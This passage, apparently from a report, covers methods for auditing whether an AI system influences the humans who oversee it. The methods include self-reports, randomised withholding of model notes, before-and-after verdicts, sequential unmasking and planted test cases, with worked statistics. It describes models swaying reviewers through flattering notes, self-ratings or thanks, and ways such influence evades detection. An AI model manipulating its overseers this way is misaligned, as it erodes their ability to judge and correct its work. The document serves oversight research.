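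Ten pieces of information and two parties gave 20 comparisons. Answers to the question about change got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, which is no better than chance, while answers to the question about the other opinion got it wrong in 3. Some of the real effects were close to zero, where getting the direction right is largely luck.

If an overseer is asked "Did the note make you more favourable?", she could make the same mistake and say yes simply because she likes the leaflet. The question "What score would you have given without the note?" is harder to misread. Subtracting her answer from her actual score gives her own estimate of the influence in points, though her answer is still a guess about D(0), the verdict she would have reached without the note.

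A numerical answer can also record a suspicion that a yes or no would leave out. According to *The Validity of d′ Measures*, which concerns perception, people who lack confidence often fail to report something they were aware of. An overseer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the note swayed her will probably answer no, and the auditor won't learn that she had any doubt.

Single answers are also noisy. *Progressing, not regressing* examined 18 experiments on unconscious processing and found that only four had measures of awareness consistent enough to rely on. This noise can make aware people look unaware, so some apparent failures of self-knowledge may be measurement errors. Collecting answers over many verdicts would reduce this noise.

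Naming the suspected source when questioning an overseer also helps. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people made choices after seeing cues from sources they knew were only 50% reliable. When asked about the influence of those sources, they correctly reported more influence when more of the sources had favoured their choice. They had still followed the sources, so their reports were useful to the researchers but had not protected the participants from the influence.

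### The case for continuing to ask

Asking overseers whether the system influenced them takes almost no effort, so an organisation can put two questions to every overseer about every verdict. Most other ways of detecting influence require someone to prepare special cases or to work without the system, which is practical for only a fraction of verdicts.

An overseer can also name a channel of influence that nobody thought to test. Suppose a reviewer mentions that the model thanks her warmly at the end of each session and that she has started to feel unkind when she fails its work. An audit that only hid the model's recommendations would miss any effect of the thanks. After hearing her report, someone can remove the thanks from half of the sessions and see whether her scores change. Her report only has to suggest a good experiment here, so it doesn't matter much if she is wrong about the size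 of the effect.

A Danish trial gives some idea of which channels of influence people can name. In *The impact of influences in a medical screening programme invitation* (2023), Jauernik, Rahbek and colleagues gave 589 passers-by one of seven pamphlets each about screening for an invented disease. One pamphlet was neutral, five each used a different method of encouraging people to take part, and one combined all five methods. Of those who read the neutral pamphlet, 32% said they would take part, compared with 80% for the combined one.

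The researchers then asked readers whether the pamphlet was helping them make their own choice or directing them toward the choice it favoured, and where in the pamphlet it did so. Among those who felt directed, the share who could point to the method varied greatly.

| Method used in the pamphlet | Felt directed | Pointed to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out harms and stressing benefits | 29 of 75 | 17 |
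| Frightening language | 22 of 74 | 14 |
| All five methods | 30 of 75 | 22 |
| Explicit recommendation | 26 of 74 | 6 |
| Flattering statistics | 15 of 69 | 3 |
| Appointment already booked | 25 of 74 | 3 |

Some readers even noticed missing information, which Nisbett and Wilson would have expected to be difficult. But the general question of whether readers felt directed was nearly useless. Across the six persuasive pamphlets, 33% said they did, compared with 28% for the neutral one. If an overseer's reports had that sensitivity and false alarm rate, an admission would raise a 30% probability of influence to only 34%, and a denial would lower it to 28%. The comparison is rough, because the question was about the pamphlet's aim, not its effect on the reader, and even the neutral pamphlet invited people to do something. Still, it is a good reason to ask overseers where any influence came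 from, as well as whether there was any.

### Why a denial shouldn't clear anyone

Organisations could make matters worse by using these reports to decide who keeps supervising the system. If the most strongly influenced overseers are the least likely to say so, this would tend to keep them in place and remove those who admit being influenced.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system hasn't influenced 70 of 100 overseers, has slightly influenced 20 and has captured 10. Of the uninfluenced, 10% mistakenly report influence, while 60% of the slightly influenced and only 10% of the captured admit it. Removing everyone who reports influence removes 7 + 12 + 1 = 20 people. Of the 80 who remain, 9 are captured, so their share has risen from 10% to 11%. If 60% of the captured also admitted influence, their share would fall to about 5%. Whether removing people who report influence helps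 therefore depends on whether deeper influence makes people less likely to report it.

The best evidence comes from *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018). Students said whether they believed spanking was an effective way to discipline children. Weeks later, they read a one-sided text, stated their belief again and tried to recall their original answer. The table shows results from the first of two experiments, on a nine-point scale where 1 is the firmest version of the student's original view.

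| | Text agreed with the student | Text disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Original belief | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Belief after reading | 2.48 | 4.02 |
| Original belief as recalled | 2.48 | 3.58 |
| Actual change | 0.42 | 1.79 |
| Change implied by the student's memory | 0.00 | 0.44 |

Students who read an opposing text remembered only about a quarter of the change in their beliefs, and the fraction was the same in the second experiment. The more their beliefs had changed, the worse they recalled their original ones. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since someone who mistakes her present view for her old one makes a bigger error the more her view has changed. But the students who changed most also remembered more change than the others did. If asked, they would probably have reported more influence than the others, though still far less than there was.

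The Danish trial seems to support the link more directly. Among readers of the persuasive pamphlets, the odds of wanting to take part were less than half as high for those who felt directed as for those who didn't. But people had already decided when Jauernik and colleagues asked whether they felt directed, and the researchers suspect that those who had decided to take part were reluctant to admit being steered. Noticing the persuasion may also have helped people resist it, or people who already disliked screening may have read the pamphlet more suspiciously.

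In the study of 11 biases, however, reported influence rose with actual influence. Investors who received tailored arguments from a chatbot were also influenced more and reported more influence. So the evidence doesn't show that the people most influenced within a single session are the least likely to admit it. Nobody has tested whether overseers who are captured over months of work become less likely to report it as the influence grows. This is plausible, because an overseer who has adopted the system's standard will find that her verdicts match her own standard and notice nothing wrong.

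### When an admission has a price

A clearance procedure also gives overseers a reason to deny influence. If a reviewer would lose her role by admitting influence, she may keep quiet about any she has noticed, or stop looking for it. Most cases are uncertain, so she can deny influence without lying, just by requiring more evidence before she reports it.

An experiment on perception shows how far such a threshold can move. In *Late Positivity Does Not Meet the Criteria*, the same people reported being aware of a target 77% of the time under a liberal reporting rule and 49% of the time under a conservative one, though they had nothing at stake beyond following instructions. The experiment is only an analogy for oversight, but a threat to an overseer's job could easily have as large an effect.

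How this affects a report's value depends on who stops admitting influence. The next table uses the earlier example of the overseer who was influenced in 30% of her verdicts, and the rates for each situation are invented.

| Situation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability after a denial | After an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting influence costs nothing | 40% | 90% | 22% | 63% |
| It is costly, and she withholds half of all admissions | 20% | 95% | 27% | 63% |
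| It is costly, and she admits only clear cases | 20% | 99% | 26% | 90% |
| Admitting influence earns praise for honesty | 60% | 70% | 20% | 46% |

When admitting influence has bad consequences for overseers, they do it less often. The admissions they still make are at least as credible as before, but a denial is even weaker evidence that the AI didn't influence them. Rewarding admissions leads overseers to report influence that didn't happen.

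It is probably best for a reviewer's answer to have as few consequences as possible. If she says the AI influenced her, her verdict could be rechecked without affecting her job, and her answers could go to someone who has no say over her pay or role.

The people who question overseers have incentives too. Shanks and Newell agree with two of their critics that researchers who hope to demonstrate unconscious influence have a reason to overlook signs of awareness. A company that needs its evaluators to look independent also has a reason to question them carelessly. It can ask once, in general terms, long after the work, and record the denial. Letting an outside auditor choose the questions and their timing would be safer.

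## How can influence be measured by varying what the overseer sees?

An auditor can test whether a model influenced an overseer by changing what she sees of the model and comparing her verdicts, as researchers did with the judge in Dane County. An auditor can also record her verdict before and after she sees the model's view, or give her an old case again with different information attached. These methods don't depend on her noticing or reporting any influence, but each leaves other possible explanations for a change in her verdicts.

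### Showing the model's account at random

Suppose a model attaches a note to each piece of finished work, explaining what it did and rating how well it did it. To find out how the notes affect an overseer's verdicts, an auditor takes 400 pieces of work and removes the notes from 200 chosen at random by computer. The overseer judges all 400 in a mixed order, with the same time and tools for each. She approves 156 of those with notes (78%) and 136 of those without (68%).

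Because the choice was random, the two sets should be about equally good, so the difference of 10 points comes either from the notes or from chance. The standard error shows how much chance could contribute:

standard error = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200) = 0.044

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.044 = about 0.01 to 0.19

The notes probably make the auditor more lenient, but the effect could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. A trial of 400 cases would miss a true effect of 10 points nearly four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, she would need about 1,300 cases with notes and 1,300 without.

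The same 400 cases can test the explanation and the self-rating separately. The computer randomises the two independently, so about 100 cases come with both, 100 with neither, 100 with only the explanation and 100 with only the self-rating. The auditor can then compare the roughly 200 cases that had an explanation with the 200 that didn't, and do the same for the self-rating.

One weakness is that the overseer can see when a note is missing. If she then checks the work more carefully than she would have if notes had never existed, part of the 10 points comes from her extra care. An auditor can avoid this by always showing a note and randomising what it says.

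In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) varied the information shown to 149 members of the public. Participants compared a photograph of a criminal with three faces, all presumably of innocent people, that a recognition system had supposedly picked out. Each face came with a confidence score from the system in one task and a biographical detail in the other. The researchers had assigned the scores and details at random.

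| Information attached to the face | Average similarity rating (1–7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The scores changed how similar people rated the faces but not which face they identified. An auditor who recorded only the final choice would have found no effect, though with 110 people choosing in that task, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The biographies had a weaker effect on the ratings but a strong one on the choices. An audit should therefore record an overseer's ratings as well as her verdicts. The experiment can't show whether biographies generally sway people more than scores do, because the two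 tasks used different faces.

These participants had no training, but Stewart and Kukucka describe a similar experiment by Dror and colleagues on working fingerprint examiners. A database search normally lists the most similar prints first, but the researchers shuffled the list before the examiners saw it. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

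An auditor could shuffle a model's self-ratings in the same way, but only on cases where a false rating can't lead to a real approval. Some overseers would also guess the purpose of the test. Stewart and Kukucka could solve this problem by excluding the seven people who guessed the purpose of their study, but expert overseers of AI would probably guess it much more often.

### Effects that cancel out

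A trial can find no average effect because a system helps some people and harms others. This happened in the British study behind the finding about skilled mammogram readers mentioned earlier. Fifty professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with a program that marked suspicious areas and once without it, in random order. On average, the program made no significant difference to the readers' accuracy.

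Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They sorted the readers by how well each had distinguished cancers from normal mammograms without the program, and sorted the cancers by how many readers had missed them.

| | Change in cancers caught with the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, 45 easier cancers | +1.6 points | 0.3 to 2.8 |
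| 6 most skilled readers, 15 harder cancers | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

The first row covers 1,980 readings and the second only 90. If nothing else changed, the program led to about 32 more correct readings in the first group and 13 fewer in the second. That is a net gain of 19 out of 3,000, or 0.6 percentage points, too small for the original study to detect. The program had correctly marked only four of the 15 harder cancers, so the absence of a mark may have reassured skilled readers who would otherwise have looked again.

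The harm to skilled readers is less certain than the interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects were, which makes a striking subgroup easier to find. They also identified the most skilled readers by their results without the program, and people chosen for an unusually good performance tend to do worse the next time. The researchers doubt that this tendency explains the result, since readers' skill scores weren't reliably related to the share of cancers they caught. An auditor can avoid both problems by choosing the groups in advance and ranking overseers on a separate set of cases.

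### Comparing correct and incorrect advice

A difference between the two halves of a trial shows that the model influenced the overseer, but not whether she was right to respond. Suppose 140 of the 200 pieces of work in each half of the invented trial were sound and 60 were flawed. The same rise from 68% to 78% could then have happened in very different ways.

| | Sound work approved | Flawed work approved | All work approved | Correct verdicts |
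|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 112 of 140 | 24 of 60 | 68% | 74% |
| With notes, if they supply good evidence | 132 of 140 | 24 of 60 | 78% | 84% |
| With notes, if they only reassure | 112 of 140 | 44 of 60 | 78% | 64% |

In the second row, the notes help her recognise sound work that she would have rejected. In the third, they lead her to approve flawed work. An auditor can tell these apart only where somebody can establish which work was flawed. The auditor also needs more cases, because each comparison uses only part of the sample.

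Measuring influence this way also requires verdicts given without the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no comparison with unaided reading, so these figures don't show how much each kind of suggestion changed accuracy. If the very experienced readers would have been right 75% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 7 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have been right 60% of the time, the changes were about 22 and 15 points.

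In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again with it six weeks later. The typical reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed when reading without it, but only 39% when reading with it. Readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it.

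Both changes mean that readers raised fewer alarms the second time. Everyone read without AI first, so the same pattern would appear if readers had become more reluctant to raise an alarm for some other reason. Randomising the order, as the older British study did, would have ruled this out. The AI probably contributed, since the fall was larger on the cancers it missed (32 points) than on the false alarms (18 points), and eye tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on those cancers slightly less often than before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study.

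### A verdict before and a verdict after

The trials above estimate an average effect over many cases. To get a figure for each case, an auditor can have the overseer record a verdict, see the model's view, and then record a final verdict. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system and says it is widely used in research on decisions made with AI.

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from her first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them. Suppose the leaflet reviewer first scores a leaflet 60, sees that the model gives it 80, and settles on 75:

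weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is above 1 if she overshoots the model's score and negative if she moves away from it. If her first score already matches the model's 80, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Similarly, for yes-or-no verdicts, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first decision and the advice agree. The model may still have made her more certain, and she may have stopped checking as a result. Recording her confidence before and after the advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* did, can reveal some of this.

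The result also depends on how an auditor averages the weights. Suppose the reviewer is 2 points from the model on one leaflet and moves the full 2, for a weight of 1. On another she is 40 points away and moves 4, for a weight of 0.1. The average weight is 0.55, which suggests that she leans heavily on the model. Fitting a single weight to both cases by least squares gives about 0.10, because least squares counts large disagreements much more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for this reason. Its fitted measure can also handle several advisers at once. When people made forecasts after seeing recommendations from two AI systems, the best-fitting weights for their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own first forecast and 0.37 and 0.28 on the two systems.

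For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Researchers can calculate it over all cases or only over those where the person and the AI disagreed, and the two methods can rank systems differently. Suppose one model disagrees with a reviewer on 20 of 100 cases and she switches on 8 of them, while another disagrees on 50 and she switches on 15. The second model changed more of her verdicts, but the first was more persuasive when they disagreed (40% against 30%).

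In an experiment reported in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people agreed more often with decision aids that made human-like errors, both before and after seeing the advice. But seeing the advice raised agreement by about 5 points more when the aids had the opposite pattern of errors, because people had more disagreements with them to resolve. When people disagreed with an aid, they were more likely to give way to a human-like one. An overseer may therefore be most easily persuaded by a model that shares her blind spots, and she will have few disagreements with it that could reveal this.

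### How far should she have moved?

A weight of 0.75 isn't too high or too low in itself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with the best result anyone could get by combining their own first prediction with the AI's recommendation. In the simplest case, neither the reviewer nor the model is biased in one direction and their errors are unrelated. The best weight then depends only on the size of their typical errors:

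best weight on advice = (her error)² / ((her error)² + (model's error)²)

If her scores are typically off by 20 points and the model's by 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the model's score is 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8, so her weight of 0.75 is about right. If the model's scores are also off by 20, the best weight is 0.5 and she is deferring too much. If the typical errors are 20 and 10 but have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because her own estimate adds nothing to the model's.

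People make mistakes in both parts of this calculation. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with professional radiologists that AI predictions didn't improve performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own information. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also reports that people often underweight valuable advice. An audit that treated every move toward the model as a fault would therefore push some overseers toward worse verdicts.

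For yes-or-no verdicts, the auditor can sort cases by whether the first verdict and the advice were each right. The interesting cases are those where only one was right.

| First verdict | Advice | She keeps her verdict | She switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Resists an error | Is misled |
| Wrong | Right | Misses a correction | Accepts a correction |

Researchers use different names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three naming schemes, and someone who rightly accepts a correction shows "appropriate reliance" in one and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Reporting the four counts avoids this confusion. Comparing how often the overseer switches to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong shows whether she is using the model well or deferring to it.

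### What the first verdict does to the second

Recording a first verdict may change the final one. A reviewer who has written down 60 may not want to look inconsistent, or may have spent ten minutes finding reasons for 60. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, cite a study in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. They say that students who first said "innocent" tended to acquit and those who said "guilty" tended to convict. That pattern would appear even if the tentative verdict had no effect, because people who find the evidence weak will usually favor acquittal both times.

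A better test compares reviewers who give their own score before seeing the model's with reviewers who don't. Suppose the model gives a leaflet a score of 80. Reviewers who never see that score give the leaflet 60 on average, and those who see it from the start give 72. Those who first write down their own score average 60, then move to 66 after seeing the model's. The model's influence in ordinary work is 12 points, but the before-and-after method would measure only 6.

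The method can also indicate influence where there is none. People's scores vary from one review to the next, and someone whose first score was unusually low will tend to score higher the second time. If the model's score is also higher than her first score, the change looks like movement toward the model's advice. Some overseers should therefore do the second review without seeing the model's view, so that the auditor can subtract the change that occurs without it.

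A recent experiment suggests that making a judgment before seeing the AI's may give overseers little protection from its influence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists judge 200 mammograms. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly changed the AI's rating by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before deciding, and wrongly revised their own rating toward it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they had already given one.

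These rates are hard to compare. A radiologist who sees the AI's rating first and gives the same wrong rating might have made that mistake anyway, whereas the second rate includes only changes from a correct first verdict. The gap is also uncertain. With 180 readings of each kind, the results are compatible with giving a verdict before seeing the AI's rating reducing the problem by as much as 12 percentage points. When the AI's rating came with a heatmap of the areas that affected it, both rates fell to about 17%. But radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

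### The same case in a new context

An auditor can also show an overseer a case she judged months ago, with her earlier notes removed and new material added. If her verdict changes, differences between people or between cases can't explain it.

Dror and colleagues first tried this on five fingerprint experts. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* explains that the experts had agreed to be tested but didn't know when, or whether, test prints would arrive. Each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match in a real case five years earlier. According to Jarrett (2006), in *…And how fingerprint experts are biased by context*, the researchers falsely told them that the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their verdicts. Nobody re-examined prints without a misleading story, so the study couldn't show how many would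 have changed their minds anyway.

Dror and Charlton (2006) added that comparison. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with a story that contradicted the expert's earlier verdict, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

| | Pairs re-examined | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| With a contradicting story | 24 | 4 (17%) |
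| With no story | 24 | 2 (8%) |

Stewart and Kukucka, like many others, cite the 17%. But the experts also changed 8% of their verdicts with no story, so the best estimate of the story's effect is about 8 percentage points. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly −10 to 27 points. The experiment shows that experts contradict themselves, but on its own it is weak evidence that the stories caused them to.

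A larger study also suggests that some inconsistency is normal. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners prints they had judged about seven months before, without any biasing story. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed verdicts became "inconclusive", and examiners were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult. Judgments about whether a model's research plan is safe are probably less repeatable than fingerprint comparisons, so an audit of AI overseers would need a larger sample to distinguish influence from ordinary inconsistency.

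The stories in Dror and Charlton's experiment always contradicted the earlier verdict, so any change of mind would look like influence. An auditor can improve on this by also showing the overseer the model's view on some cases where it agrees with her earlier verdict. If the model influences her, she should change her mind less often than usual on those cases and more often than usual on cases where it disagrees.

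The overseer may also recognise an old case and repeat her verdict to be consistent, which would hide the influence. Recognition is less likely with fingerprints, which look much alike, than with a transcript in which a model did something memorable. An auditor also can't simply reverse the order, showing a case first with the model's argument and later without it, because the overseer may remember the argument.

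### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have turned some of these ideas into a procedure for routine casework called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner sees the evidence first and other relevant information later. Otgaar and colleagues describe an expanded version in which experts see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

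Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding a facial recognition system's scores until the examiner has recorded a decision. The examiner could revise the decision after seeing them, as long as the file showed the change. They acknowledge that this wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but it would make its possible influence visible.

An overseer could work the same way. Suppose the reviewer records a score of 55 for a leaflet after reading it, 57 after checking a medical reference and 70 after reading the model's note. Of the 15 points she added, 13 came after the note, and someone can ask what in the note justified them. The split depends on the order, though. If she had read the note before the reference, each might have changed her score by a different amount, just as AI summaries influenced shoppers more when they came before the customer reviews. Where several orders are reasonable, randomising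 them would show how much the order matters.

Experts may disagree about which evidence to examine first. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the police interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording first and then read the transcript. Those who favored the recording called it the most accurate and unbiased evidence, but others worried that the child's visible emotions could sway them. Overseers of AI systems would face similar questions about evidence such as a model's record of its own reasoning, which could be raw evidence of what the model did or part of its case for approval.

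Some crime laboratories keep examiners from seeing anything irrelevant to the comparison, but *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection that context makes decisions more accurate. It also describes Bill Thompson's reply, a model in which irrelevant information leads examiners to demand less evidence for a match. In the model, this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

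For AI oversight, delaying the model's account is usually better than withholding it, because the account may point to an error the overseer would have missed. Agarwal and colleagues found that extra information about the case improved radiologists' performance, although AI predictions didn't. But neither delaying nor withholding the account removes all influence. An overseer judging an answer can't avoid its confident tone, and as Recchia and colleagues point out, she may already know what the model would claim.

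### When the overseer's standard has already moved

The Dane County trial could not have detected a gradual shift in the judge's standard, and neither could the other designs. If months of reading the model's notes have raised the leaflet reviewer's pass rate from 65% to 80%, she may now pass 80% of leaflets whether or not she sees the notes, and a randomised trial would show no difference.

The trial itself can cause some of this shift. If the overseer learns the model's standard from the cases with notes, she will also apply it to the cases without them. The difference between the two halves then shrinks as the model's influence spreads.

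Comparing an overseer's verdicts before and after she sees the model's advice can be just as misleading. In this invented example, the scores she gives before seeing the advice drift toward the model's, while she still responds to the advice in the same way.

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Her first score | 60 | 76 |
| Model's score | 80 | 80 |
| Her final score | 75 | 79 |
| Movement after seeing the model's score | 15 points | 3 points |
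| Weight of advice | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An auditor who tracked how many points she moved would think the model's influence had almost disappeared, and one who tracked the weight of advice would see no change. Most of the influence is now in her first score, as it was for the people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment who came to see more faces as sad before the AI answered.

Her recorded first scores have moved closer to the model's. This is only a clue, because the model may have improved, or she may have learned something true from it. Having her rejudge cases from before she used the model would show whether her standard had changed, but not whether the model was responsible. An auditor could compare her with overseers who had done similar work without the model over the same months, if any were willing. Otherwise, the auditor needs a reference point outside her judgment, such as planted cases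 with known answers or a reader who has never worked with the model.

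## How can cases with known answers show a change in the overseer?

An auditor can test an overseer with planted cases, which are items whose answers are known independently of her judgment, mixed unannounced into her ordinary work. If she flags 80% of planted faults in January and 60% in June, something has changed, even if she gives the same verdicts with and without the model's notes. Working out what has changed is harder and requires the auditor to plant sound work as well as faulty work.

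### Making a planted case

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a proposal for testing AI judgment in science, describes the basic steps: establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference and introduce one known change. For the leaflet reviewer, an auditor could change a side effect's frequency from "1 in 100" to "1 in 1,000" in a leaflet that two pharmacists have checked. The auditor could leave another checked leaflet unaltered as a sound item.

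The auditor then gives each leaflet an ordinary file name, date and model's note, and adds it to the overseer's queue. The overseer should know that some cases are planted, because secret testing would damage trust, but not which ones. Someone must remove each altered leaflet after her verdict so that it never reaches a patient.

The faults planted in June must be as hard to find as those planted in January. The simplest way to ensure this is to make all the cases at the start and divide them randomly between the two periods, so that only chance can make one set harder. But if the model's style changes, cases made at the start may stand out in June. Newer cases would blend in better, but the auditor would first have to test them on other people to learn how hard they are.

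### Airports and crime laboratories

Airports have used planted cases to test screeners for years. Their X-ray machines add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

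Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the images for realism. They judged 34% to be artificial or implausible in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for images of bags and 65% for images of loose items in trays. A screener who learns to spot these oddities will score well without getting better at finding real weapons, and an overseer could similarly learn to recognise an auditor's style of error.

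Crime laboratories mostly use announced tests, which are often too easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on one company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and that its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. But in a 2023 test, none of the four bullets came from the gun in question, and 19% of answers were false matches, excluding those for one easy bullet. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match, and an announced test can create this kind of expectation.

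According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Report of the Ombudsperson* (2024), most forensic laboratories don't test their staff blind, though about 26% of federal ones do. The Houston Forensic Science Center is an exception. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team there invents suspects and addresses, prepares evidence and submits it under the names of real police officers who have agreed to this. The team aims for blind tests to make up 5% of each section's casework.

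By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. They spotted some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the team began writing with the wrong hand. Another clue was a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. This helps the team fix its mistakes but also encourages analysts to look for tests.

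A "satisfactory" rating in the Houston fingerprint results doesn't always mean that the right person was found. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from a US research centre for forensic statistics, covers 376 planted prints. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was on file. In all but two of these cases, the database search had failed to offer them that person. Hundl and colleagues counted such cases as satisfactory, which is fair to the examiners but is little evidence of whether the laboratory would find the right person. An overseer who reads only an AI-written summary depends on what it includes, just as the examiners depended on the search results.

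Accuracy also depended on difficulty. Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 68% of the prints that a software tool rated as good, but for 31% of those it rated as poorest. If an auditor planted good prints one year and poor ones the next, an examiner whose skill hadn't changed would seem to have become much less accurate.

Houston's firearms tests show why auditors should also count inconclusive answers. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report that examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out items from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 74% of comparisons of items from different guns and 31% of those from the same gun. This is partly because the laboratory deliberately included many similar guns. Still, an overseer could also avoid approving faulty work by marking doubtful work "unclear". Scurich and Albright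 recommend scoring every answer and asking for a confidence rating with each judgment.

### Tests of people who review AI

AI oversight has few examples of planted cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator Apollo Research, proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents inside frontier AI companies, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. The companies would then report how many flaws got past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They could also plant flawed proposals for major decisions, such as deploying a model, and count how many the responsible staff overrule.

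Apollo has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI on cases with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They expect such tests to overstate what reviewers catch in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Similarly, *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

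In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't test people or count false alarms, but the result is a good reason to plant omissions as well as mistakes.

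### Seeing less or objecting less

An overseer may flag fewer faults because she has become worse at recognising them or because she has become less willing to object. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each item seems faulty to her to some degree. Faulty items seem more faulty on average, but some sound items seem worse than some faulty ones, so she has to choose how faulty an item must seem before she flags it.

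Discriminability (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression the overseer gets from faulty items and the average she gets from sound ones. The criterion (c) is the strength of impression at which she starts to flag items, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A higher criterion means she needs a stronger impression before she objects.

An auditor can estimate both from the hit rate, the share of faulty items she flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items she flags:

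d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Suppose she flags 80% of planted faults and 10% of planted sound items in January:

d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

The next table compares January with two possible results for June.

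| | January | June, if she objects less | June, if she has lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Sound items flagged | 10% | 3% | 24% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 2.12 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
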